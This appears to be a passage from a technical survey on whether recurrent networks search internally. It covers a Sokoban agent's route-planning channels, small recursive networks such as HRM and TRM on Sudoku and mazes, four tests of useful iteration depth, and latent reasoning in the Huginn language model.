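Guez and colleagues tested their agents on levels with up to seven boxes, without enlarging the board. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with seven boxes than with four, but stayed above 90%. The smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points. I2A, an earlier agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model of the game before it moves, had lost 34 points in the same setup.

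Of the three agents, only I2A has built-in look-ahead, yet its performance dropped the most on harder levels. I2A also solved fewer ordinary levels, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a small drop on harder levels is a poor measure of how far an agent looks ahead.

There are 24 ways to match four boxes to four targets and 5,040 ways to match seven. A program that checked every matching would have 210 times as many to check with seven boxes, but DRC(3,3) runs the same nine layers per move however many boxes there are. Its small loss suggests that it uses a method that needs less computation. Extra boxes also don't change the size of the board or the distances across it. A network that works out routes for all the boxes at once would have little trouble with a few more.

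The complete network cannot run on larger boards because its last layers require a fixed-length list of numbers. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a much smaller read-out. It estimates the next move at every square and combines the estimates into one decision, so it works on a board of any size. On medium levels, it predicts the original network's move only about 78% of the time, so some failures on larger boards may come from the read-out.

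With this change, the network solved 64 (13%) of 484 published levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, compared with 45% of the levels that fit within 10×10. The largest levels it solved have nearly four times the area of a training level.

Size only partly explains the drop from 45% to 13%, because the published collections also differ greatly in difficulty. A breakdown by collection is available, though its totals differ slightly from those behind these percentages. Without any thinking steps, the network solved 56 of the 110 larger levels from three collections, but only 3 of the 370 from the others.

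Thinking steps added little on these larger levels. Choosing the best number of steps for each collection raised the total from 59 to 67. But larger levels usually take more moves, and the network runs three ticks for every move, so it gets extra computation even without thinking steps.

### A corridor that extra time cannot lengthen

Taufeeque and colleagues also built zig-zag levels, which are long but straightforward. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, and larger levels have more and longer lanes. The agent solved every size up to 15×15 but none of the larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. On those, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

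In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the cause by tracing how the network builds a route. The network extends the route square by square, and the activation (internal signal strength) marking the route fades with distance. On a 40×40 level, the route could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares.

A simplified calculation shows why more time does not help. Suppose that each new square of the route has 80% of the activation of the square before. After k squares, the activation has fallen to

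0.8ᵏ

of its original strength, which is 11% after 10 squares and 1% after 20. If the network needs at least 3% to continue, the route stops at 15 squares, whether the network runs for 20 ticks or 2,000.

The two signs of search appeared together on long prefix-sum strings, but they don't in this agent. It benefits from a few thinking steps on 10×10 Sokoban levels, but no number of steps lets it solve a 16×16 zig-zag. Extra computation helps a network solve more problems only while each step still adds something to the answer.

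The failure is also weak evidence about whether the agent searches. A zig-zag corridor has almost no alternative routes to compare, so even a network that chose perfectly between routes would fail if its internal representation of a route faded after 15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the explanation by strengthening the weights that maintain and update the network's memory. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. They also tried a level where one branch of the route leads to a dead end. The original network solved this level at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40, while the strengthened network solved it at 40×40.

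The paper's main text gives the multiplier for the 40×40 level as 1.4. Its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct. The simplified calculation suggests why the larger multiplier could do harm. A multiplier of 1.2 raises the 80% to 96% per square, which leaves 44% of the activation after 20 squares. A multiplier of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows with distance and a wrong route never fades.

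These successes show that the network's method of building routes can work over longer distances than its trained weights allow. They are not extrapolation by the trained network, because the researchers changed the weights.

### Reading the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals because they thought behaviour alone could not show whether the agent plans. An agent that excels at Sokoban and benefits from extra time might only have learned complex rules of thumb. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose actions influenced by them. This standard is looser than the definition of search, because an agent could meet it by repeatedly improving a single plan.

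Their main tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 weights and did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly, so the network must have worked out much of this information itself.

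Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes became more accurate over 15 extra ticks, which is as much computation as five thinking steps. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one, the network starts with a route that looks good but is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

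Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the activation pattern that the probe associated with "never" at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it.

When the agent only had to walk the long route, it solved the level that way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. When it had to push a box along the long route, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most about a third of the time.

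The agent therefore acts on its plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a route changes for the better. A network that only corrected a route when the route ran into a wall could produce the same examples without comparing that route with another.

### Why the 2024 study doubted that the agent searches

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar study on their own DRC(3,3), using standard hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. By altering the activations the probe read, they could redirect a push in about half of all attempts. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted any new direction that did not immediately trap the box. If they steered the agent towards a poor plan and then stopped, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

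The agent's plan grew longer and more accurate with each thinking step, and it improved faster while the agent was pacing than at comparable moments in other levels. This suggests that the agent uses extra time to improve its plan. Researchers could also read a plan from a ResNet, which cannot benefit from waiting, so a network can have a plan without gaining from extra computation.

They then looked for the other parts of search: rival plans, a value for each plan, and a mechanism that picks the best one. In one level, the probe first showed one route for a box and later a different one, but they found no evidence that the network held two plans at once.

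The researchers looked for values by training probes to predict the agent's own estimate of its future reward. A probe that covered the whole board was almost perfect, but probably because it counted the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes that covered one square at a time were less accurate, and the researchers found no pattern of separate values for separate plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, because they found no rival plans, no values for such plans, and only a weak link between thinking steps and A\*'s node counts.

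Two features of the method would make rival plans hard to see. The probes assigned one direction to each square, so they could not show two routes leaving the same box. Their training data also left out the first five steps of every level, because the plan was still forming then. If routes compete mainly while a plan is forming, those are the steps where rivals would be most visible.

### Two routes for one box

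In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same trained network and inspected its channels and the weights that connect them. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, most of them tied to a particular direction. A high activation in a "box down" channel at a square means the agent plans to push a box down from there. A route is a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

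One of their examples has a single box and two equally good routes to the target. The sketch below shows such a level, where B is the box, T is the target, and d or r on a square means the box is pushed down or right from there.

```
B r r d
d . . d
d . . d
r r r T
```

The network first marks short pieces of route leading away from the box and towards the target. Its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, usually in a straight line. Weaker weights add turns, which take over where the straight line can't continue. Negative signals at walls and the target stop the routes from running past them. Both routes are already visible during the agent's first time step, and at B the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active.

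These two channels inhibit each other, so the stronger one gradually suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" has a slight advantage because its weights reinforce it a little more strongly. By the end of the second time step, it dominates, and the route that starts by going right fades. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

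The network thus holds two candidate routes at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them. But both routes are equally good, so this example does not show the network rejecting a route because of where it leads. The level with a dead end provides that evidence. In that level, a route growing backwards from the target reaches a fork and continues straight up, the direction the network's stronger weights favour. It hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall.

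The second wall produces a strong negative activation, which spreads back along the route to the fork. The other branch then becomes active and leads to a solution. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this intervention at similar moments in 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 49% for channels that store imminent ones. The lower figure is less surprising given that negative activations in those channels also come from other sources, including the winner-takes-all mechanism.

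This pruning resembles dead-end filling, which also works back from a blocked end to a junction. But in the Sokoban network, alternative branches compete at the junction, so weakening one allows another to take over.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kind of extension weights in four more networks that they trained separately, and most of these networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, that pattern had formed by 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

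### How far the two verdicts really differ

The 2024 and 2025 studies reached different verdicts on the same set of weights.

| Part of search | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | Plans that change over time, but no rivals at the same moment | Two routes for one box active together |
| Evaluation | No separate value found for each plan | Activation strength works like a value and falls when a route hits a wall |
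| Selection | No mechanism found | The stronger direction suppresses the others |
| Verdict | Probably no search (low confidence) | Something close to bidirectional search, and a mesa-optimiser |

The definition of search barely changed between the two studies, and Taufeeque and colleagues still used much the same one in slides for a 2026 conference talk. The disagreement over candidates and selection is therefore due to new evidence, and the later study is more convincing. It shows that two routes are active together and that the choice between them fails when researchers remove the relevant connections.

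Whether the agent evaluates its plans depends more on how evaluation is defined. The 2024 study looked for an estimate of how good each plan's outcome would be, and a path channel's activation matches that poorly. Training penalises every step the agent takes, so longer routes are worse, but the activation does not measure route length.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network selected the longer one, which reached the target with the higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it selected the shorter one. The network seems to select whichever route connects first and most strongly.

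But a procedure with this kind of selection rule can still be search. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, extends every route one step at a time and accepts the first to reach the goal. It needs no separate score because shorter routes arrive first. In ordinary play, the network's routes also grow about one square per layer, so the first to connect is usually the shorter one. If breadth-first search counts as search, it is reasonable to say that the agent searches for a route for each box, and the negative verdict of 2024 was mistaken on that point.

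Calling the agent a mesa-optimiser is a stronger claim, because a mesa-optimiser must also represent its objective explicitly, and the conference slides describe only "sort of a value function" in the network. The preference for reaching targets seems to lie partly in the weights that start routes at targets and extend them. Whether that counts as representing an objective is debatable, and depends more on the definition than on the evidence.

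*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by the same team at FAR AI, had already called the agent a mesa-optimiser, largely because of its behaviour, before there was internal evidence for the label. A commenter asked whether the extra steps might just let the network extract more complex features from the board without searching, as a deeper feedforward network would. Nobody could rule this out at the time. The path channels now provide good evidence of search for the routes of individual boxes.

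They do not show that the behavioural signs were good evidence of search, because both signs seem to depend heavily on how the network extends its routes. Extra time lets pieces of route grow until they meet. Extra boxes add more routes to extend in parallel, and the network fails on larger boards when the routes fade. A network that extended and pruned one route per box, without ever holding two alternatives, could respond to extra time, extra boxes and larger boards in much the same way. Guez and colleagues were right that their kind of agent plans, but the two signs could not have shown that it chooses between alternative routes.

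Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot yet explain how the network, which handles each box separately, decides when to switch from one box to another. This decision matters greatly in Sokoban. In one of the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it dealt with a different box first than it did without waiting. The gain from thinking steps may therefore depend partly on a computation that nobody has yet traced. It is unknown whether the network compares different orders of boxes or chooses one by some simpler rule.

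## Small recursive networks on Sudoku and four tests of useful depth

Sudoku shows more clearly than Sokoban when a solver has to compare alternatives. Applying the rules repeatedly is enough to solve many puzzles. On harder ones, the solver also has to try a digit and see whether it leads to a contradiction. Several small recurrent networks now solve most of these harder puzzles, and some do better when they run for longer, but this doesn't show that they try out digits.

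### Where the rules run out

A finished Sudoku has the digits 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 block. A solver that uses constraint propagation keeps a list of the digits still possible in each empty cell. When a list shrinks to one digit, the solver writes it in and crosses it off the lists of the other cells in that row, column or block. The solver also writes in a digit when only one cell in a row, column or block can still take it. Each new digit may settle other cells, so the procedure repeats until the grid is full or nothing changes.

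Like dead-end filling, constraint propagation only removes what the rules forbid. It never tries a digit to see whether it works. Puzzles that need a longer chain of deductions take more rounds of propagation, so a network that had learned this procedure could gain from extra computation and solve harder puzzles without comparing alternatives.

In the sketch below, four empty cells form the corners of a rectangle, and the braces show which digits each can still take.

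```
{1,2}  . . .  {1,3}
  .             .
{2,3}  . . .  {3,4}
```

Every list has two digits. If each digit also has other possible places in its row, column and block, propagation can go no further. A solver can try a 3 in the bottom-right corner. The cell above it must then be 1 and the cell to its left must be 2, which leaves no digit for the top-left corner. The 3 is therefore wrong, so the bottom-right corner must be 4. This is a small search, because the solver proposes a candidate, works out its consequences and rejects it in favour of another.

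Experienced players know this pattern as an XY-wing and cross out the 3 immediately. How soon a solver must resort to trial and error therefore depends on how many such patterns it already has as rules.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures a puzzle's difficulty by counting the guesses that tdoku, a fast Sudoku program, has to take back. The puzzles in its Sudoku-Extreme collection average 22 such guesses, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. The most widely used Sudoku dataset requires only elementary techniques, so solving it would not be evidence of search. A network that solves Sudoku-Extreme must either try alternatives in some form or have learned much richer rules than tdoku's.

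### Two networks and a thousand puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights in two transformer modules, one of which updates more often than the other. HRM runs for up to 16 segments, each a short series of updates that produces a complete answer and passes the model's internal state to the next segment. Training scores the answer after every segment, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their networks by scoring only the final answer.

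Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM. It keeps a current answer y and a working memory z alongside the puzzle x. In each cycle it computes

z ← f(x, y, z), six times, then y ← f(y, z), once.

Three cycles make one step, and TRM takes up to 16 steps. Each step applies 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, so reusing its two layers gives TRM an effective depth of up to 672 layers.

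Both networks learned from only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles and TRM solved 87.4%. On Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes with long solutions, HRM solved 74.5% and TRM solved 85.3%. The two TRM figures come from different versions of the network. The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku solved no mazes, and the version that scored 85.3% on mazes solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles. A feedforward transformer of HRM's size solved none of the Sudoku puzzles or mazes.

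The test puzzles come from the same collection as the training puzzles, and the mazes are the same size in both sets, so these results are impressive but do not show extrapolation.

The Sudoku networks also trained on many more examples than the 1,000 original puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau added 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle, for example by relabelling the digits, which made about a million examples. Wang and colleagues used shuffled Sudokus too. The maze results depend much less on this kind of augmentation, since TRM trained on eight rotations and reflections of each maze, and Wang and colleagues report none for HRM.

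### What the extra iterations add

HRM does gain from extra computation on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues trained a version on 3.8 million puzzles, letting it run for at most eight segments, and it solved more puzzles when they let it run for 16. Running longer hardly helped on ARC-AGI, a benchmark where the solver must infer from a few examples how to transform coloured grids.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind that benchmark, analysed HRM in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of HRM when it ran in the same loop. Allowing eight passes through the loop in training instead of one doubled the score. But much of that benefit remained when the network ran only once at test time. A network trained with up to 16 passes and tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network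 trained and tested with one.

At least on ARC-AGI, the loop therefore helped more by improving the weights during training than by improving the answer to a given puzzle. As with the separately trained Thinker agents, comparing networks trained with different numbers of iterations does not measure how much any one network gains from extra computation.

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer at intermediate steps and thought that its behaviour on Sudoku resembled depth-first search, with backtracking at dead ends, but they did not claim to have identified its algorithm. Ren and Liu (2026) examined individual puzzles more closely in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and reached a less favourable conclusion.

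HRM's error, averaged over all test puzzles, falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, the error usually falls quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either drops abruptly to zero or never reaches it. The average is smooth because these drops happen at different times on different puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that recurrent networks steadily reduce the number of wrong cells over 16 steps, while a plain transformer does not. An averaged curve like this cannot show that each answer improves gradually.

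During the level stretch, HRM is often close to a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a region of internal states containing both a right and a wrong fixed point. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer the right fixed point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently.

The wrong grid breaks few rules. Ren and Liu count violations as

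E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(count(d, u) − 1, 0),

where u runs over all rows, columns and blocks and d over the digits, so a row with three 5s adds 2. E is zero only for a legal grid. Between the wrong and the right fixed point, E rises slightly before it falls to zero. A procedure that only ever reduced violations would therefore get stuck at the wrong one. Ren and Liu say that it would be premature to conclude that HRM works this way.

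They also gave HRM almost finished puzzles, with a single row or a single cell left blank. It kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and it got some puzzles with one blank cell wrong at every segment. A network that works each problem out should need fewer steps on easier ones. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and its method did not generalize to trivial ones. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

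Repeated attempts helped much more. Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning, since careful reasoning should benefit less from several tries. But programs that search also benefit from restarts when they make a bad early choice. A sudden drop in error doesn't prove guessing either, since a person solving a Sudoku can also be stuck until one deduction makes the rest solvable. The wrong fixed points are better evidence of guessing, because they show that HRM often settles on a wrong grid and has no reliable way to reject it.

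### Larger puzzles and deeper puzzles

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, by Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, proposes a more systematic way to judge whether extra iterations are useful. It distinguishes larger problems, which have a bigger input, from deeper ones, which only need more rounds of computation.

One of their tasks illustrates the difference. The network receives a graph with one marked point and must identify the other points connected to it, directly or through others. The obvious method marks the starting point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, so the number of rounds equals the distance to the farthest connected point. Networks trained on graphs of 8 and 12 points failed on larger ones. But when every graph had 16 points and only the distance to the farthest connected point increased, some networks trained on distances of 2 and 3 still did well at distances of up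 to 12.

Viakhirev and colleagues test extra iterations only on problems of fixed size, because an update that fails at larger sizes will fail however many times it is repeated. Longer prefix-sum strings and bigger mazes are usually deeper problems too, so a failure on them could come from either their size or their depth.

The study compares seven existing designs, including a TRM-style network, with one of its own. All of them trained with 16 iterations on 800 examples per difficulty level, without augmentation, and the researchers then tested them with up to 128. Their own design builds in some knowledge of Sudoku, since cells exchange information along rows, columns and blocks. It also uses recall, and a penalty discourages movement in the last training iteration:

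penalty = ‖z_T − z_{T−1}‖,

where z_T is the internal state at the end. The penalty teaches the network to make its final state a fixed point.

### Four tests and what can imitate them

Viakhirev and colleagues propose four tests of useful depth, each with something that can look like success but isn't.

| Test | What the network must show | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising accuracy | Accuracy on problems harder than any in training increases past the training depth | Accuracy that is good because training covered similar problems, and stays flat with more iterations |
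| Timing that follows difficulty | The answer settles later on harder problems, and it is right | An internal state that simply moves for longer on harder inputs |
| Gradual formation | The right answer gains ground over many iterations | A guess that is there after one iteration and only gets polished |
| Lasting answer | Further iterations neither change nor spoil the answer | A guess that stays the same for a while as the state keeps moving |

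The tests are meant to be used together. For instance, an answer that never changes may be wrong from the start, in which case accuracy will not rise.

The researchers trained their Sudoku network on grids with up to half the cells empty and tested it on emptier ones. At the first difficulty level beyond its training, it solved no puzzles with three iterations, 19% with 16, and 34% with the best iteration count up to 128. Its answers took more iterations to settle as the puzzles got harder, from about 3 on the easiest to about 20. The correct digits rose steadily in the network's ranking of possible answers, and its internal state converged. The network therefore passed all four tests. Another version, trained with 32 iterations, improved from 43% to 48% when run for longer.

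These percentages count any legal grid as correct, because only 5.9% of the boards at that level have a single solution. At least 28 of the 34 points must therefore come from boards with several solutions. Constraint propagation alone cannot finish such a board, since no valid rule can exclude a digit that leads to a legal grid, so the network has to choose one solution. But it could do this without search, by picking a digit arbitrarily and continuing with propagation, and an arbitrary pick is more likely to work when a board has several solutions.

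The network's answer matched the stored solution on 6.2% of boards, close to the share of boards with only one solution. The researchers infer that the network solves nearly all of the single-solution boards. The figures are consistent with this, but similar percentages alone do not prove that the matched boards are the single-solution ones.

On the graph task, the network solved 92% of problems at the first unseen level. Running it past 16 iterations changed nothing, but this doesn't count against the network, because even the deepest graphs need only 12 rounds. The result shows extrapolation to deeper problems without a gain from extra computation.

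Training the same design without the penalty on late movement cut Sudoku accuracy at the first unseen level from 34% to 3%, although the network still fitted its training puzzles perfectly. Small differences between internal states shrank by about 6% per iteration with the penalty and grew by about 11% without it. On the graph task, peak accuracy was slightly higher without the penalty, at 97%, but on some levels it fell by up to 37 points by iteration 128.

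When the researchers penalised changes in the decoded answer instead of the internal state, the network solved none of the harder Sudokus, so keeping the answer stable was not enough. A converging state was not enough either, since a version without the connections along rows, columns and blocks converged fastest of all and solved nothing. Convergence is also not always necessary, because DT-Net solved every large loop-free maze while alternating between two states.

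HRM and TRM depend on augmentation, but when Viakhirev and colleagues added it to their own network's training, accuracy on harder Sudokus fell from 34% to 5%, although the network still solved the training levels. Augmentation did help one of their TRM-style networks that had failed to learn. The paper gives inconsistent accuracies for the TRM-style design without augmentation. The introduction gives 0%, while the main results give 14% on the harder puzzles with 16 iterations and 21% with more.

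In a test on addition, more iterations kept the networks' answers stable but did not let them handle carry chains longer than their training depth. The number of rounds an addition problem needs is known exactly, because it equals the longest run of carries. The researchers trained 25 networks with only eight iterations and tested them on runs of 16 and 28 carries, where average accuracy was 6% and 2%. One of the first five networks had done well on these problems, but that success did not hold up in the larger sample.

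Viakhirev and colleagues say that passing the four tests does not show which algorithm a network has learned. This limit is very important when asking whether a network searches. They treat constraint propagation as the target algorithm for Sudoku. On addition, which requires no search, their TRM-style networks settled after about 15 iterations when the longest run was 16 carries. A procedure that passes a carry from column to column would produce this almost ideal timing.

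Gradual formation of the answer may even count against search. A solver that tries digits and backtracks can spend most of its time on a wrong branch, then reach the solution soon after it finds the right one. Its answer would appear suddenly, as HRM's often does. Propagation fits a test for gradual formation much better because it adds a few certain digits in each round.

### When an answer can no longer change

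Part of the lasting-answer test can be proved. Let zₜ be the internal state after t iterations and δₜ = ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ the distance it moves in the next one. The total movement still to come is

Rₜ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂ + …

The output head turns each state into an answer. The decision margin μ is the largest distance such that every state closer than μ to zₜ gives the same answer as zₜ.

If Rₜ < μ, the answer will never change again. The straight-line distance from zₜ to any later state zₛ cannot exceed the length of the path between them, so

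‖zₛ − zₜ‖ ≤ δₜ + … + δₛ₋₁ ≤ Rₜ < μ.

Every later state therefore lies within the margin and gives the same answer. For example, if the next movement is 0.4 and each one after it is half the size of the last, they add up to 0.8, so with a margin of 1 the answer can't change.

That guarantee fails when the movements do not add up to a finite total. Suppose the state is a single number, the answer is its sign, and each iteration subtracts 0.1. Starting from 10, the answer stays positive for about 100 iterations and then turns negative. Someone who stopped after 50 unchanged answers would wrongly think the network had finished. Even shrinking movements can have this problem, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Viakhirev and colleagues found a similar combination of an unchanging answer and a moving state in Huginn, a language model with a recurrent block.

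The proof also shows how a network's answers can settle later on harder puzzles without any search. Suppose that the movement starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth per iteration, so that δₜ = 0.9ᵗ and Rₜ = 10 × 0.9ᵗ. The answer is then certain to be final by iteration 29 if the margin is 0.5, and by iteration 51 if the margin is 0.05. If harder puzzles leave the network with smaller margins, its answers may settle later on them for that reason alone.

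The proof does not guarantee that the final answer is right, since HRM's wrong fixed points can also satisfy its condition. In practice, researchers also have to estimate Rₜ from the movements they have seen. Still, the study's results matched the prediction. Among 164 trained networks that could do their task, 17 had converging states, and none of those lost more than 0.4 percentage points with extra iterations. Of the networks whose states drifted apart, 22% lost more than 10 points, as did 30% of those in between.

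### Adding search around the network

A program outside the network can make the comparison that the network may not make itself. Ren and Liu's voting is a simple example, and three methods from 2026 go further.

Equilibrium Reasoners, by Huang, Geng and Kolter, start from random internal states in training, to encourage the network to reach the same result from any of them. At test time, they run from several random starts and choose among the answers. They reach 98.8% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, but the test puzzles are again as hard as the training puzzles. When Viakhirev and colleagues trained a version of the same design on easier puzzles without augmentation, it solved only 1% of the harder ones.

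*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of cells that each see only their immediate neighbours and update at random moments, so two runs on the same puzzle can end differently. One run of 2,048 steps solved 75.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Making 512 runs and keeping the answer with the highest confidence raised this to 92.7%. When computation was limited, dropping runs that duplicated others gave similar accuracy with as little as a quarter of the computation.

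Parallel runs also helped with deeper puzzles. A network trained on Sudokus with at least 31 given digits solved 66.1% of a set of harder puzzles, some with as few as 17, in a single run. With 2,048 runs, it solved 98.5%. Etcheverry and colleagues call this exploration a simple random search, since no run uses information from another. More runs raise the chance that at least one is right, whatever the network does within each run.

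They needed no parallel runs for the mazes. A network with about 10,000 weights, trained on 9×9 mazes, solved all the 201×201 mazes in 13,000 steps. Bansal and colleagues' best networks had solved 74% of them. Signals spread along the corridors, and then dead ends closed from their tips backwards. Each of these mazes has only one solution, so filling in the dead ends would be enough to solve it.

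Input-conditioned search is the closest match to ordinary trial and error. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, leave a trained TRM unchanged and wrap a search program around it. If TRM's own answer doesn't pass an acceptance rule, the program finds the cells where TRM is least certain. It writes a different digit into one of them, treats that digit as one of the puzzle's givens, and runs TRM again from the beginning. The program ranks the results first by whether they keep the added and original digits, then by how highly TRM's halting signal rates them. It keeps the best few and adds another digit to each. If this fails, it tries relabelled or rearranged versions of the puzzle.

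In the four-cell example, the program would try the 3, TRM would compute what follows from it, and the program would drop the 3 if TRM's grid contradicted it. The table compares this method with extra depth. No method could check its answers against the rules when choosing among them.

| Method | Where the alternatives come from | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | None | 86.0% | 91.6% |
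| TRM with many more steps | Answers at different steps of one run | 98.1% | 85.1% |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | Random starting states | 98.8% | 87.4% |
| Input-conditioned search | Added digits or path cells, and restated puzzles | 99.7% | 99.1% |

On Sudoku, extra depth alone reduced TRM's error rate from 14.0% to 1.9%, though part of this gain may come from the selection rule, which keeps the answer with the best halting score from the whole run. Search then reduced the error rate to 0.3%. With about the same computation, input-conditioned search made 92% fewer errors than the best method that only ran TRM for longer, and the other methods did not match it even with over a hundred times more computation.

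Longer runs did not improve accuracy on the mazes. They solved 91.6%, the same as standard runs, even when Shi and colleagues used a checker to pick out any correct path that appeared. Without the checker, accuracy fell because the selection rule sometimes selected a wrong path over a correct one. The added search raised accuracy by 7.5 points over standard TRM, which more steps alone had not done.

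Most of the benefit on Sudoku came from trying digits. In a test on about 49,000 puzzles, trying digits alone scored 99.75%, restating the puzzles alone scored 98.82%, and doing both scored 99.81%.

Shi and colleagues also examined why more steps fail. In one case, TRM had settled so firmly on a wrong grid that another step changed its internal state by less than one part in a million. Writing in a tentative digit raised the change to over 20%, and TRM then moved to the correct solution. In a set of failed puzzles, adding random noise to the settled state never led to a correct answer, while adding it at the start sometimes did. If TRM could reliably reject a bad grid, it should have left these states without outside help. These experiments do not rule out that TRM compares alternatives in the first few steps, before it settles.

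## Language models given more depth or more tokens

Shi and colleagues added search to a small network by running it inside a program. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) of a text, can do something similar by itself. It can write an attempt, check it and write another. It produces longer texts by adding each new token to its input and running again.

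Most language models are transformers that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers once. There are three ways to give such a model more computation before it answers. Its designers can repeat some of its layers, a user can insert filler tokens such as dots, or the model can write out its reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought.

Filler dots, written reasoning and repeated layers add different kinds of computation. In a model with 60 layers, each layer can use only what the layer below computed for the current token and earlier ones. The longest chain of dependent steps leading to the answer is therefore 60 layers, even if 300 dots come before the answer. The dots only let the model do more work in parallel. Written reasoning lengthens the chain, because each token produced at the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer. With 300 written tokens, the chain could be about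 300 × 60 = 18,000 layers long. Repeating layers also lengthens the chain, without adding any text.

| Extra computation | What it adds | What a gain could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | More steps in sequence, inside the network | A useful internal update, which might or might not be search |
| Filler tokens | More work in parallel, at the same depth | Use of the extra positions, perhaps to hold several candidates |
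| Written reasoning | More steps in sequence, passed on through text | Search in the text, with or without search inside the network |

### Huginn and its repeated block

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers repeats r times, and two more layers produce the prediction. The input passes through

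2 + 4r + 2

layers, or 132 when r is 32. The block receives the input again at every repeat, as in Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall. In training, r varied at random around an average of 32.

Geiping and colleagues hoped such a model could explore several directions at once in its internal state instead of following a single line of thought. That would be search, but their benchmarks measure only whether the answers improve.

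On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Huginn solved none of the problems with one repeat and 34.8% with 32 repeats. Easier tasks needed fewer repeats. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, eight were nearly enough. The number of useful repeats also depended on the prompt. On a set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repeats when the prompt had no worked examples, but only after 32 when it had 25 or more.

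Huginn rarely ran with a single repeat in training, so the rise from 0% to 34.8% shows that it needs the repeats it trained with, but not that it benefits from additional ones. It also wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the score reflects extra tokens as well as extra repeats.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, separated the effect of depth from that of extra tokens by making Huginn answer immediately, without written reasoning. Its GSM8K score rose from 3.11% with 4 repeats to 4.93% with 32, a gain of 24 correct answers out of 1,319. The score then stayed between 4.6% and 4.9% up to 256 repeats. With written reasoning, the same model scored 24.9% under the same strict marking.

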